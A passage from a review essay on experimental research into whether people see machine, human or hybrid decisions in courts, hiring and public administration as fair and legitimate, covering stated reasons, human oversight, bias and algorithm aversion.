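| Machine alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 | 4.83 |

People preferred an official who used a computer but stayed highly involved in the decision to one who worked without a computer. Much of this preference comes from expected accuracy. When Hermstrüwer and Langenbach held accuracy ratings constant, the preference shrank and was only marginally significant.

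Participants thought the machine alone was about as accurate as the human alone but less fair, so accuracy does not explain why it came last. This conflicts with Chen and colleagues' finding that doubts about accuracy were the largest single reason for the fairness gap. The tasks may explain the difference, since people may trust a computer to forecast employment but not to assess a defendant's credibility. If so, better software would remove only part of the objection to machine rulings, and the remaining part would be easiest to see in tasks that people already think computers do well.

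In policing, unlike in the other two settings, the human alone scored no higher than the machine alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that Americans had lost trust in the police after repeated abuses, such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020. The machine also scored about 0.2 points lower in policing than in the other two settings, so distrust of the police may have lowered both ratings, the human's more than the machine's. The result is therefore weaker support for the substitution hypothesis than it first appears. High involvement still scored best, perhaps because people hoped that the officer and the computer would check each other.

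### Which part of a judge's work may a machine do?

Hybrid decisions also do well in a legal setting. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) asked 264 people to rate a legal decision and told them it came from a human, an AI or both together. Participants rated the AI's procedure as less fair and its treatment of people as less respectful, but they rated the hybrid decision much like the human one. However, the sample was small. If the three groups were equal, the experiment had only about a 60% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Chen and colleagues found for bail, so it could easily have missed modestly lower ratings for hybrid decisions.

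"Hybrid" can also mean automating some stages of a judge's work more than others. In *Algorithms in the court*, Dovilė Barysė and Roee Sarel divided that work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out, for example by writing the verdict. They asked 269 Lithuanians, about half of whom had been to court in some role, how much automation at each stage would best ensure a fair verdict. For gathering information, 40% chose a middle level. Only 17% to 21% did so for each of the other stages, where the most common answer was a low level. Lawyers wanted less automation than other people did for carrying out the decision.

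Barysė and Sarel had expected people to trust computers more with analysis than with gathering information. They suggest that people may be used to search engines. The sample was not representative, and the question was about fair outcomes rather than fair procedure. But if the pattern holds elsewhere, approval of a judge "assisted by AI" may not extend to hybrid courts where a program scores a defendant's risk or drafts a ruling. People who approve may be picturing a judge with a good search tool, but these programs do the analysis and suggest the decision.

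### What do stated reasons add?

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested the effect of stated reasons on 4,250 people, chosen to match the German population in age, gender and education. Participants read decisions about an Afghan asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted bilingual daycare near home, and a graduate who had applied for a master's programme. Some decisions carried an official's signature, and others stated that they were fully automated.

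The notices also differed in the reasons they gave. In the daycare case, some mothers read only that there was no place for their child. Others also read that the authority had followed the applicable regulations, or that places depended on the capacity of the centres that parents chose. Two further versions included a reason specific to the mother's own case. In the causal version, she read that none of her chosen centres had a free place, and in the counterfactual version, that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

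Reasons about the individual case made a large difference. The fairness gap between human and automated decisions was about half a point or more with no reasons or only general ones, but 0.17 points with a causal explanation and 0.21 with a counterfactual one. Compared with no reasons, a causal explanation raised the rating of a human's decision by about 0.8 points and that of an automated decision by about 1.2. Hearings did not narrow the gap when both the machine and the human judge held them. People rated an automated decision with a causal explanation an estimated 0.6 points higher than a human's decision with no explanation. An authority that now issues refusals without reasons could therefore seem fairer if it automated them and gave reasons specific to each case.

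The gap closed more fully in some cases than in others. With individual reasons, it almost disappeared for university admission (0.06 and 0.08). For the asylum seeker, it was 0.18 and 0.22, which was not statistically significant but could still be real. In the daycare case, it remained significant at 0.26 and 0.36, down from 0.63 without reasons. The counterfactual explanation also did worse than the causal one in this case, regardless of the decision-maker. The mother had asked for a place within walking distance, so being told to look further away may have sounded more like blame than help.

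Even the empty sentence about applicable regulations raised the rating of human decisions by about 0.4 points, nearly half as much as a causal explanation did. It raised the rating of automated decisions by 0.3 points, a quarter as much as a causal explanation. When a human decided on university admission, the empty sentence did about as well as the individual reasons. People seem to demand more substance from a machine, possibly because they assume that an official who signs a letter has thought about the case. But participants could not check whether any of the reasons were true, so a machine that gave a specific but false reason would presumably have received the same rating.

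The style of an explanation seems to matter less than whether it addresses the person's case. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) ran some of the first experiments on this, using refused loans, frozen bank accounts and similar automated decisions. They compared four styles of explanation: how much each fact counted, what would have changed the result, a similar past case, and statistics about people of the same age, gender or occupation. When each of 325 British participants saw only one style, or no explanation, the style made little difference to their ratings.

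Another 65 participants saw all four styles of explanation for the same refusal, and they rated the one citing a similar past case lowest. In one example, an insurer denied a driver its cheapest rate because a comparable customer had later had an accident. In interviews, people objected to judging one person by another's record. Litigants normally receive one explanation from one court, so the experiment that showed each participant a single style is closer to their situation. One interviewee complained that with an automated system there was "no sense of negotiation". Stated reasons cannot fix that, because they come after the decision and do not let the person respond.

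### Do people want procedure or fewer mistakes?

An appeal does allow a response, but people might value it only because it can correct a mistake. If so, appeals and human reviewers would matter less as machines improved. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested this in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* They used a conjoint experiment, in which participants repeatedly choose between two options that differ in several features. A computer sets each feature at random, so researchers can estimate how much each one changes the chance that people choose an option.

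The researchers asked 1,919 American job seekers which of two hiring systems they would prefer to face, and repeated the question eight times with new pairs. In one pair, the first system let an AI decide and wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants. In the second system, an AI made suggestions and a human decided, with an explanation, but the process wrongly rejected 30%. The table shows the average effect of each feature.

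| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that people choose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human takes part in the decision | 27.2 |
| Rejected applicants can ask a human to look again | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

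A human's involvement thus influenced choices about as much as a large fall in errors. If people valued appeals only for correcting errors, they should value them much more at a 30% error rate than at 10%, because three times as many qualified applicants are wrongly rejected. But the value of an appeal changed by no more than three percentage points, and the researchers had decided in advance to treat any change of less than five as negligible. The value of a human's involvement, if anything, fell, from 28.5 points at the lowest error rate to 23.9 at the highest.

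These results count against the simplest instrumental account of procedural justice and fit the relational one, in which a procedure shows people that they matter. The results do not prove the relational account. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, applicants may doubt that appeals work at a company that makes many mistakes, or may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system makes fewer errors than stated. Participants may also have counted the attractive features in each column without working out how they interact.

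The researchers also asked directly about legitimacy. On a scale from 1 to 5, belief that AI hiring is legitimate averaged 2.85, while willingness to apply to companies that use it averaged 3.24. Some people evidently tolerate a procedure they think has no right to judge them.

### When the reviewer almost always agrees

All this seems to favour hybrid decisions. The main objection is that a reviewer who nearly always agrees with the machine only appears to supervise it. Green points out that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what oversight policies ask of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Green also argues that the policies make matters worse, because they give governments a "false sense of security" about flawed algorithms and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the official who signed. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare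 the phrase "human in the loop" to the environmental claims companies use to look greener than they are.

In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, participants who were told how much a human official was involved in machine decisions rated low involvement as clearly less fair than high involvement. But they still rated decisions with a mostly passive official as fair as ordinary human decisions.

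People seem much less alert when they have to work out for themselves what the human does. Wang and colleagues included two kinds of human involvement. In one, the AI made suggestions and a human decided. In the other, the AI screened the applications and a human chose among those that passed, so nobody saw the applicants the AI had rejected. For a qualified person the AI wrongly screens out, the second system is no better than an AI that decides alone. But participants valued it almost as much as the first, at 25.7 points against 28.7, and the difference did not grow as wrongful rejections became more common.

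Mentioning a human does not always help. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Yurrita and colleagues in which adding a human supervisor to a lending algorithm did not change how fair people thought it was. The results may differ because the human in the hiring experiment made the decision, while the one in the lending experiment only supervised. If so, courts have an incentive to say the judge decides even when the software does most of the deciding. Litigants would struggle to detect this because they rarely know how long a judge spent on the file or how often the judge disagrees with the machine.

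Cost also creates pressure to relax human oversight. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that general-purpose AI automates the analysis itself, so checking it properly means doing the work again. The promised savings therefore depend on less oversight. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach concede that their most popular procedure replaces no human labour. A court that adopts AI to clear a backlog will find it hard to staff the version that people consider fairest.

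A reviewer can often agree with a machine without rubber-stamping its rulings, though. If the machine is right 95% of the time, a careful reviewer should agree with it in about 95% of cases. The review should be judged by whether the reviewer catches the errors in the other 5%.

### What supervision does to accuracy

Reviewers did badly at this in the experiment reported in *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024). The researchers asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American teenagers had scored on a maths test. For each teenager, participants received an estimate from either a statistical model or another person, and the researchers kept the two sources' estimates almost identical. Some participants had to submit the estimate unchanged, while others could adjust it.

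Participants who could adjust the model's estimates changed 63% of them, but made them slightly worse on average. The typical error was 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 when nobody could intervene. Participants also changed the worst estimates a little less often than the others (60% against 64%) and by smaller amounts. One likely reason is that they saw the same few facts as the model, so both made errors on unusual teenagers. Even so, the chance to adjust made participants 7 percentage points more likely to choose the model's advice over a person's. Most also wanted a human to monitor important algorithmic decisions almost always.

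A machine's mistakes can also mislead the person reviewing its work. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system, and incorrect advice affected their judgments.

Professional judges have more experience and often more information. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a trial in which judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, so their agreement was not automatic. In a study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information it did not have. Other judges did worse when they departed from its advice. The review also reports longer sentences for Black offenders, which suggests that bias causes some of these departures.

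The same review describes an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people with algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. A hybrid decision may therefore be more accurate than an unaided judge's but less accurate than the machine's recommendation. One reason for the hybrid's popularity is that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants expected the version with high human involvement to be the most accurate procedure. They may be wrong, at least for forecasts based on information the machine already has.

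Supervision has purposes besides accuracy. A judge can show mercy, notice circumstances that the software has no field for, and answer publicly for the result. But these benefits also require a reviewer who really examines the case. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes testing whether reviewers have the time, expertise, evidence and authority to disagree, as well as protection from their organisation when they do. Green would go further and bar an agency from using an algorithm until the agency has published evidence that its form of oversight works and the public has approved the plan. A court could gather some of that evidence by having its judges review a trial set of old cases, in which some recommendations contain known errors, and counting how many they correct.

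## When do people prefer a machine to a human decider?

Most people would rather take a case to a human judge than to an algorithm. In Yalcin and colleagues' second experiment, participants expected the human judge to cost more but were still much more willing to bring a case before the human. The difference in willingness was 1.04 standard deviations, about twice the difference in trust.

In some experiments, however, the preference for a human decider weakens or reverses. According to the substitution hypothesis, this happens because people distrust the human. But people can have other reasons to choose a machine, such as expecting it to be more lenient or finding it less embarrassing to be judged by one. An experiment supports the hypothesis only if distrust of the human caused the change.

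### When people know that the human is biased

In an online experiment, about 120 people imagined applying for jobs at two companies, one where an experienced manager made the decision and one where an AI system did. Participants thought the AI would be more impartial, placing it at 4.2 on a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is). But 77% wanted the manager to decide on their own application. They also thought the manager would give them a better chance of getting the job, and one participant explained that a machine would ignore their charm.

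The same researchers then told 369 people outright that the human was biased. Participants imagined applying for a job, a loan or a university place, or trying to keep a job during layoffs. They could choose a human with preferences about characteristics such as race, gender and age, or a computer program that ignored these characteristics.

| What participants knew about the human | Chose the human | Chose the program |
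|---|---|---|
| Biased in their favour | 63% | 37% |
| Biased, but in an unknown direction | 37% | 63% |
| Biased against them | 19% | 81% |

This is the clearest reversal in the research. The researchers invented the official's bias and varied it between groups of participants, so we know the bias caused the change.

It is less clear that participants cared about fairness. The researchers asked which procedure they would prefer if they wanted to get the job, loan or place, which invites people to pick the decider most likely to favor them. Most chose the biased human when the bias helped them, but 37% turned down this advantage, which is better evidence that some people value impartiality for its own sake. The researchers also told participants that the program was impartial, and people who distrust their courts would have no such assurance about a court's software.

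A hint of bias had a weaker effect. In a third experiment, 318 people imagined that they managed a shop and were applying to a department store, where either the current manager or an AI would interview them and decide. Some read that people in their profession respected them, and others that people looked down on them. Of the respected applicants, 19% chose the AI, compared with 41% of the others. Most of the second group still chose the human, despite having reason to think that the manager would look down on them. Litigants may likewise suspect that a judge is prejudiced, but they seldom know it.

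### Sharing out real money

In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) found that participants chose an algorithm over a person about 64% of the time in a setting with real money and no known prejudice. The 192 participants, nearly all of them students in Germany, first earned tokens through luck in a coin toss, effort in counting zeros, and talent in solving a puzzle from an intelligence test. Each participant then learned what a partner had earned and chose whether a person or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's tokens. The person was a stranger who was paid a flat fee and told to be fair. Participants made this choice six times, with different partners.

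Chugunova and Luhan tested whether fear of bias explained this by first asking everyone which of two paintings they preferred. Even a trivial grouping can lead people to favour their own side. In some sessions, participants learned which painting their partner and the potential human decider had chosen. If they wanted to avoid bias, they should have picked the algorithm more often when the human shared their partner's taste. But they picked it 64.6% of the time when the human shared their partner's taste, 63.4% when the human shared their own, and 63.3% when nobody's choice was public.

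Distrust of a biased human therefore does not seem to explain why most participants chose the algorithm. A taste in paintings is a weak source of prejudice, and the human deciders did not favour their own group. Still, participants noticed that bias was possible, because they rated decisions about a third of a point lower when the paintings were public. A more general distrust of humans may also have mattered, since participants who thought it easy for humans to be unbiased were slightly more likely to choose a human, although this result was only marginally significant.

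Participants may have preferred the algorithm more because it reflected many people's views than because it was a machine. Chugunova and Luhan had told them, truthfully, that it drew on a survey in which several hundred people said what a fair distribution would be. The alternative was one stranger's opinion. The researchers doubt that participants were simply avoiding the risk of an eccentric decider, since risk tolerance did not predict their choices. But someone comfortable with risk can still think that hundreds of people are a better guide to fairness than one.

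The algorithm in effect copied the answer of a randomly chosen survey respondent, rather than applying the majority view. For example, when one partner had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, 76% of respondents had left the tokens where they were, so the algorithm did the same with a probability of 76%. Because it made a separate draw for luck, effort and talent, it could combine answers that were inconsistent with each other. As a result, 13% of its decisions followed no recognised principle of fairness, compared with 3% of the humans' decisions.

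Participants later rated each decision without knowing how much money the tokens were worth. They rated the humans' decisions about a quarter of a point fairer on a seven-point scale, even after Chugunova and Luhan controlled for how the tokens had been divided and for the algorithm's inconsistencies. Getting the decider they had asked for did not affect their ratings. Inconsistency had a much larger effect, lowering ratings by about 1.4 points for humans and the algorithm alike, so a more consistent algorithm would probably have received higher ratings overall.

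So a group that mostly chose the algorithm also rated its decisions as slightly less fair. For courts, the later fairness rating is more relevant than the earlier choice, because litigants can rarely choose their judge but are bound by the ruling.

### Punishment and bad news

People who have done something wrong may have reasons to avoid a human judge. Researchers studied this in a laboratory game. In each round, four players received 200 points each and decided how many to contribute to a common project. Every point contributed gave each player half a point, so the contributor lost half a point while the group received two. Anyone who contributed less than the full 200 was fined, and could choose whether a computer or a human observer imposed the fine.

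In one version of the game, the computer and the observer followed the same table of fines. In another, each offence had a mild and a severe fine, and the computer picked between them at random while the observer decided which to impose. In a third, players did not know the fines in advance.

In the second version, a player who had paid in 100 points would lose either 95 or 150. The computer's fine would average 122.5 points, so a player who cared only about points should choose the observer if the observer was more likely than not to be mild, and the computer otherwise. Players preferred the computer when they had broken the rule badly and were uncertain how severe the fine would be. They may have expected a human to be angry with them.

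A player who has kept all the money may avoid a human observer because the observer is likely to react as an honest person would. This is a kind of distrust, but it differs from the kind the substitution hypothesis describes. If courts offered defendants a choice, some of the demand for machine judges might come from people who expect a human judge to detect their dishonesty.

Players generally rated fines from the computer and the observer as about equally fair. But when the observer could have imposed the severe fine and chose the mild one, players rated it as fairer than a mild fine from the computer, apparently because the observer had chosen to be lenient.

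*For me or against me?* reports six experiments, with 2,794 participants, that compared reactions to decisions by an AI and by a human. When a decision went against them, people thought the AI was fairer than the human and reacted less negatively, because the AI seemed unemotional. Presumably a refusal is easier to accept if it cannot be the result of dislike or a bad mood.

This appears to conflict with the fairness gap that Chen and colleagues found. But their participants judged John Smith's defeat, whereas the participants in these experiments reacted to decisions about themselves. These experiments also concerned decisions in organisations, not courts.

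Distrust plays some part here, because people suspect that a human's feelings have influenced the result. But they suspect humans in general, including those with a good reputation, so this gives little reason to expect a larger effect where judges are in disgrace. The AI's advantage also depends on people believing that it is neutral, and the advantage shrank when the researchers reminded participants that AI can be biased. In 2018, 58% of Americans already thought that computer programs would always reflect some human bias, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies.

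### Does inequality make algorithms more attractive?

People often start to lose confidence in an institution when they see evidence that it treats groups unequally. *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* (Bigman, Yam and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of such evidence in medicine. In four experiments, participants imagined that they had COVID-19 symptoms and that two nearby hospitals were short of equipment. A doctor decided which patients had priority at one hospital, and an algorithm decided at the other. Some participants first read about real differences in infections or deaths between racial groups or social classes.

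| Participants | Measure | Without the information | With the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,060 Americans | Preference for the algorithm, 1 to 5 | 2.04 | 2.77 |
| 416 students in Singapore | Preference for the algorithm, 1 to 5 | 1.96 | 2.41 |
| 483 Americans | Preference for the algorithm, 1 to 5 | 2.03 | 2.39 |
| 860 Americans | Share choosing the algorithm | 19% | 26% |

Preference for the algorithm rose in every experiment, but the average participant still preferred the doctor. The effect was strongest among people who had most to fear from unequal treatment. In the first experiment, Black participants' preference for the algorithm rose from 2.02 to 3.09, roughly neutral, while white participants' rose only from 2.06 to 2.40. In Singapore, the information affected students who placed themselves low on the social ladder but not those who placed themselves high. In the last two experiments,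 the differences between racial groups were in the same direction but not statistically significant. The overall effect in those two experiments was only marginally significant when Bigman and colleagues included people who had failed their attention checks.

In the third experiment, Bigman and colleagues tested whether distrust of physicians explained the result, and found that it did not. They also measured belief in doctors' authority, asking for instance whether patients have a duty to obey a doctor they disagree with. Among Black participants, this belief fell from 3.34 to 3.05 out of 5 after they read about racial differences in deaths, but the fall accounted for only about a tenth of their shift towards the algorithm. Most of the shift must have another explanation, such as a wish for a decider that cannot see a patient's race.

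How people explain inequality also seems to affect whether they prefer a machine. *External attribution to economic inequality increases algorithm preference* (Wu, 2025) reports seven experiments with 961 participants in total. People who attributed inequality to causes outside the individual became more inclined to prefer algorithmic decisions in settings that included healthcare and recruitment. Someone who thinks society is unfair to the poor has a reason to want a decider who does not share society's prejudices. These results support the substitution hypothesis only indirectly, because blaming circumstances for poverty is different from distrusting a particular official.

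In *Inequality threat increases laypeople's, but not judges', acceptance of algorithmic decision making*, Ludwig, Heineck and colleagues (2024) confronted some of 298 members of the German public, and some of 267 Bavarian judges, with the threat of unequal legal judgments. This raised the public's acceptance of algorithms in court by 0.24 standard deviations, a small effect whose true size could be anywhere from almost zero to about twice that. The public's general attitudes to algorithmic decisions did not change. The judges were more sceptical to begin with, and the threat did not make them more accepting. A court that wanted to introduce machine rulings might therefore meet more resistance from its own judges than from the public.

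Kim and Peng's 2024 study of Americans, as summarised by Biały and colleagues, found that members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI-based judicial decisions more than the majority population did. This is consistent with the idea that experience of unequal treatment makes people more open to machines. Participants overall still preferred human judges and saw AI decisions as riskier and less permissible, although AI received slightly higher social approval in cases where fairness was the central issue.

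Distrust of judges could plausibly explain the difference between groups, but ethnicity is a poor measure of distrust because groups also differ in age, income and experience with technology. And a history of discrimination could make minorities suspicious of both judges and software. In a later survey of 614 Americans, Kim and Peng (2026) found that people were less likely to accept AI in criminal sentencing and hiring when they thought it excluded certain groups or made people vulnerable.

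The type of dispute may also matter, whatever people think of judges. *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI*, by Fujita and Watamura, reports two studies in Japan in which preferences for an AI or a human adjudicator varied systematically with the content of the case, and differences between individuals did not fully explain the variation.

### Trusting the more biased decider

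People do not always prefer the decider they consider less biased. *Consumer Responses to Algorithmic Decisions* (Demirdag, 2022) reports four experiments in which 3,121 online workers imagined decisions about loans, bonuses and purchases. In all four, participants thought humans made more biased decisions than algorithms but trusted the humans more. Demirdag calls this "bias tolerance".

The most demanding test involved 1,280 people who imagined that a bank had approved or refused their loan. Half read that the outcome was unfair, for instance that the bank's agent or algorithm had refused them despite judging them more likely to repay than other applicants. Participants as a whole still trusted the human more, although Demirdag had expected that such blatant unfairness might make the algorithm look better. Demirdag reports that bias tolerance persisted even among those unfairly refused.

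The name is slightly misleading, because bias did reduce trust in the human deciders somewhat. In the first experiment, on loans and bonuses, each additional point of perceived bias went with 0.38 points less trust. People still trusted the humans more, because the humans' other advantages added nearly five times as much trust as bias took away.

Demirdag's explanation is that people value emotion in a decider. In the bank experiment, participants saw the human as more emotional and more biased than the algorithm. Perceived emotion was associated with higher satisfaction about three times as strongly as perceived bias was with lower satisfaction. These are correlations between participants' answers, so they do not prove that emotion was the cause. The human's advantage over the algorithm also did not extend to satisfaction with the decision, either in that experiment or in a later one in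 which every applicant was refused.

Emotion seems to have opposite effects in different experiments. In *For me or against me?*, the AI's lack of emotion made an unfavourable decision seem fairer, whereas Demirdag's participants were more satisfied with deciders they saw as emotional. These findings may be compatible, since someone may think a decider without feelings is fairer and still place more trust in one who can sympathise.

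Bias tolerance is harder to reconcile with the experiment in which 81% of people rejected a human who was biased against them. One difference is that those people knew the bias would harm them personally and could choose a program that was certain to ignore it. Most of Demirdag's participants had only a general impression that humans are biased, and each judged a single decider instead of choosing between two. People seem to tolerate ordinary human failings but not a specific human who is prejudiced against them.

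A person who tells a pollster that judges are biased may be expressing a general impression of the courts, which probably does little to make a machine attractive. A defendant who believes that the local judge punishes people of his or her race more harshly has a much stronger reason to want a machine.

### Why preference is not legitimacy

Even when distrust turns people towards a machine, they may not think any better of it. In an example with invented numbers, people rate from 1 to 7 how far a decider has the right to rule on their case, and give a human judge an average of 5.0 and a machine 4.2. Then a bribery scandal cuts the judge's rating to 3.5. The machine's rating is still 4.2, but it is now 0.7 points ahead, and a poll would probably find that most people prefer it.

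The table adds two other ways in which the machine's rating could respond to the scandal.

| Invented case | Judge | Machine | Which do people prefer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scandal | 5.0 | 4.2 | The judge |
| After it, with the machine's rating unchanged | 3.5 | 4.2 | The machine |
| After it, if the scandal also damages the machine | 3.5 | 3.8 | The machine |
| After it, if people place new faith in the machine | 3.5 | 4.8 | The machine |

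If people were polled only on which decider they prefer, the result would be the same in the last three cases. The substitution hypothesis predicts that people become more willing to accept machine rulings, but this happens only in the final case. When the scandal damages the machine as well, people prefer it but think it has less right to rule than before, as the spillover hypothesis predicts.

Most of the experiments that found a shift towards machines could not distinguish between these cases. Participants who rejected a biased official, or who let an algorithm share out their tokens, had to pick one of two deciders and could not reject both. The scale in Bigman and colleagues' first three experiments ran from definitely choosing the doctor's hospital to definitely choosing the algorithm's, so answers could shift towards the algorithm simply because people thought less of doctors. Their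 question about a duty to obey comes close to measuring perceived legitimacy, but they asked it only about doctors. Ludwig and colleagues measured acceptance of the algorithm itself. Their result is the best sign here that a threat to fairness in human courts can improve a machine's own standing, though the improvement was small.

Other favourable ratings need the same caution. Watamura and colleagues mention an experiment in which 958 Dutch people rated automated decisions as more useful than those of human experts in important judicial matters, but a system can be useful without having legitimate authority. People may also go along with a machine for reasons unrelated to its authority. In another experiment, participants were more willing to act on an AI system's verdict about a controversial moral issue when the verdict matched their own beliefs, but this agreement did not make them trust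 the system more or think it fairer.

So a preference for a machine does not show that people see it as legitimate. In the invented example, people would stop preferring the machine as soon as an honest judge replaced the corrupt one. Even while the preference lasted, people who lost their cases would be no more convinced than before the scandal that the machine had the right to decide them.

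## What does a visible mistake do to trust in a machine?

Most participants in the experiments so far rated or chose a machine without having watched it work. But a machine that rules on thousands of cases will get some wrong, and the public will hear about a few of those mistakes. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for the tendency to prefer a human to an algorithm that performs as well or better. The best-known evidence comes from people who have seen the algorithm make mistakes. If a visible mistake quickly turns people against a machine, any acceptance it gains from distrust of human judges may be short-lived.

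### Betting on the worse forecaster

The founding result comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reported five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In the first study, 361 people in a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania acted as admissions officers for a business school. They predicted how well real students had done compared with their classmates, using eight facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

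The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions and learned the true result after each. Another saw the model's predictions for 15 students along with the true results. A third group saw both its own predictions and the model's, and a control group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own for ten more students, earning a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the true result. The table shows their choices. The counts come from *An example data analysis*, a teaching text that reproduces the study from the original data.

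| What participants had seen | Participants | Bet on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 91 | 65% |
| Their own predictions | 90 | 63% |
| The model's predictions | 90 | 26% |
| Both | 90 | 23% |

Of the participants who had not seen the model perform, 64% bet on it, compared with 24% of those who had. Seeing their own mistakes didn't put people off betting on themselves, even though those mistakes were larger than the model's. In the ten paid predictions, participants missed by 27 percentiles on average and the model by 22, so those who bet on themselves usually gave up money.

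The other studies varied the task, the payment and the human forecaster. Two asked a total of 1,446 online workers to rank US states by number of airline passengers. The model's errors were about half as large as the participants'. In another study, participants chose between betting on the model and betting on a stranger's predictions. In every study that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it. Of the participants who saw both forecasters, 83% saw the model do better. Even those who saw the model do better bet on it less often than people who had never seen it perform, though this difference was not statistically significant in the smaller airline study.

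Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. The table compares people who had seen neither forecaster with people who had seen both.

| Study | Confidence in the model | Confidence in the human |
|---|---|---|
| Students, against oneself | 3.04 → 2.63 | 2.70 → 2.66 |
| Airlines, smaller study | 3.40 → 3.29 | 2.85 → 3.03 |
| Airlines, larger study | 3.75 → 3.36 | 2.92 → 2.90 |
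| Students, against a stranger | 3.30 → 2.87 | 3.11 → 2.97 |

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake. In their study, the model and the humans actually made different mistakes, and the humans' were worse, which makes the contrast more striking. Reactions to the algorithm were also harsher in Mok and colleagues' loan experiment and Tariq and colleagues' admissions experiment, where the human and the algorithm made identical mistakes.

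But lost confidence does not fully explain the bets. After seeing both forecasters, participants were on average about equally confident in the two, and most people who were equally confident still bet on the human. Participants were also more willing to bet on the model when the human forecaster was a stranger than when it was themselves, perhaps because people resist an algorithm that would replace their own judgment. This resistance might help explain why the Bavarian judges in Ludwig and colleagues' study were more sceptical of algorithms than the public. Litigants don't decide their own cases, so the study with the stranger is closer to their position.

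### How well has the finding held up?

Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger airline study as a replication because some similar studies before the smaller one had produced weaker results. The effect reappeared but seems to have been smaller than in the first study. Among participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 63% bet on it without having seen it perform, and 55% bet on it after seeing it perform. The re-analysis in *An example data analysis* matches the published figures for the first study, which rules out a calculation error but adds no new evidence.

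Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, tested the idea with a different task and a finer measure. They asked 452 American online workers to imagine managing a call centre and estimate how many calls would come in on a given day. The workers then saw an estimate from an "industry expert" or from "prediction software" and could revise their own. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice, from 0% (ignored it) to 100% (adopted it completely).

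Participants who had never seen the software's estimates moved 75% of the way towards its advice. Those who had watched it miss the true figure in eight practice rounds moved only 40%. Watching the human expert make the same errors did not reduce reliance on the expert, which was 58% among those who hadn't seen the errors and 64% among those who had. The difference between the effects of seeing the software's errors and the expert's was statistically significant, but the final gap of 64% against 40% was only marginally so. The experiment therefore confirms that seeing errors reduces reliance on an algorithm, but leaves some doubt about whether people end up preferring the human.

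Before seeing any errors, people often favour the algorithm. In one of six experiments in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. They moved their guesses 45% of the way towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought the same advice came from other people. Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, even though most of its control participants chose the model.

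A machine judge would probably start from a worse position than the forecasting models, because it might not have the initial advantage that they lost. In the court experiments of Chen and colleagues and of Yalcin and colleagues, people rated the machine below the human judge before either had made a known mistake.

### Mistakes by newer AI systems

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that people still respond to an AI system's errors but don't necessarily abandon it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), American psychology students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of their answers with an adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a chatbot model from early 2025. The researchers secretly told the model which answer to argue for. In the first experiment, 123 students had four conversations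 with an adviser that was always right, right half the time, or always wrong, and they learned the correct answer after each one. A fifth conversation, on a question they were unsure about, tested how much they still trusted it.

In that last conversation, the adviser with the perfect record persuaded 95% of students, and the one with a mixed record persuaded 80%. The one that had been wrong every time still persuaded 61%, more than it deserved after four errors in a row. Trust was high from the first conversation and fell only as students learned of the mistakes. When the mixed adviser disagreed with students, it persuaded 77% of them in the first conversation and 54% by the fourth.

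A later experiment by Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with other human participants. Students followed the AI 83% of the time and the humans 65%. Having a mixed record rather than a perfect one reduced the AI's influence more than the humans'. This fits the 2015 finding that people lose trust in a machine faster, but here students still followed the AI more. One likely reason is that the AI, GPT-4.5, argued better than an average student.

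Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found an even milder response. They showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool themselves on further tasks, each worth 50 cents if the tool succeeded. They offered 27 cents on average after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Based on the success rates they saw, the tool was worth 45 cents per task after one failure and 25 after five. Participants had to write their own instructions, which might explain why their offers were low, but the offers fell by only 6 cents, while the tool's expected value fell by 20.

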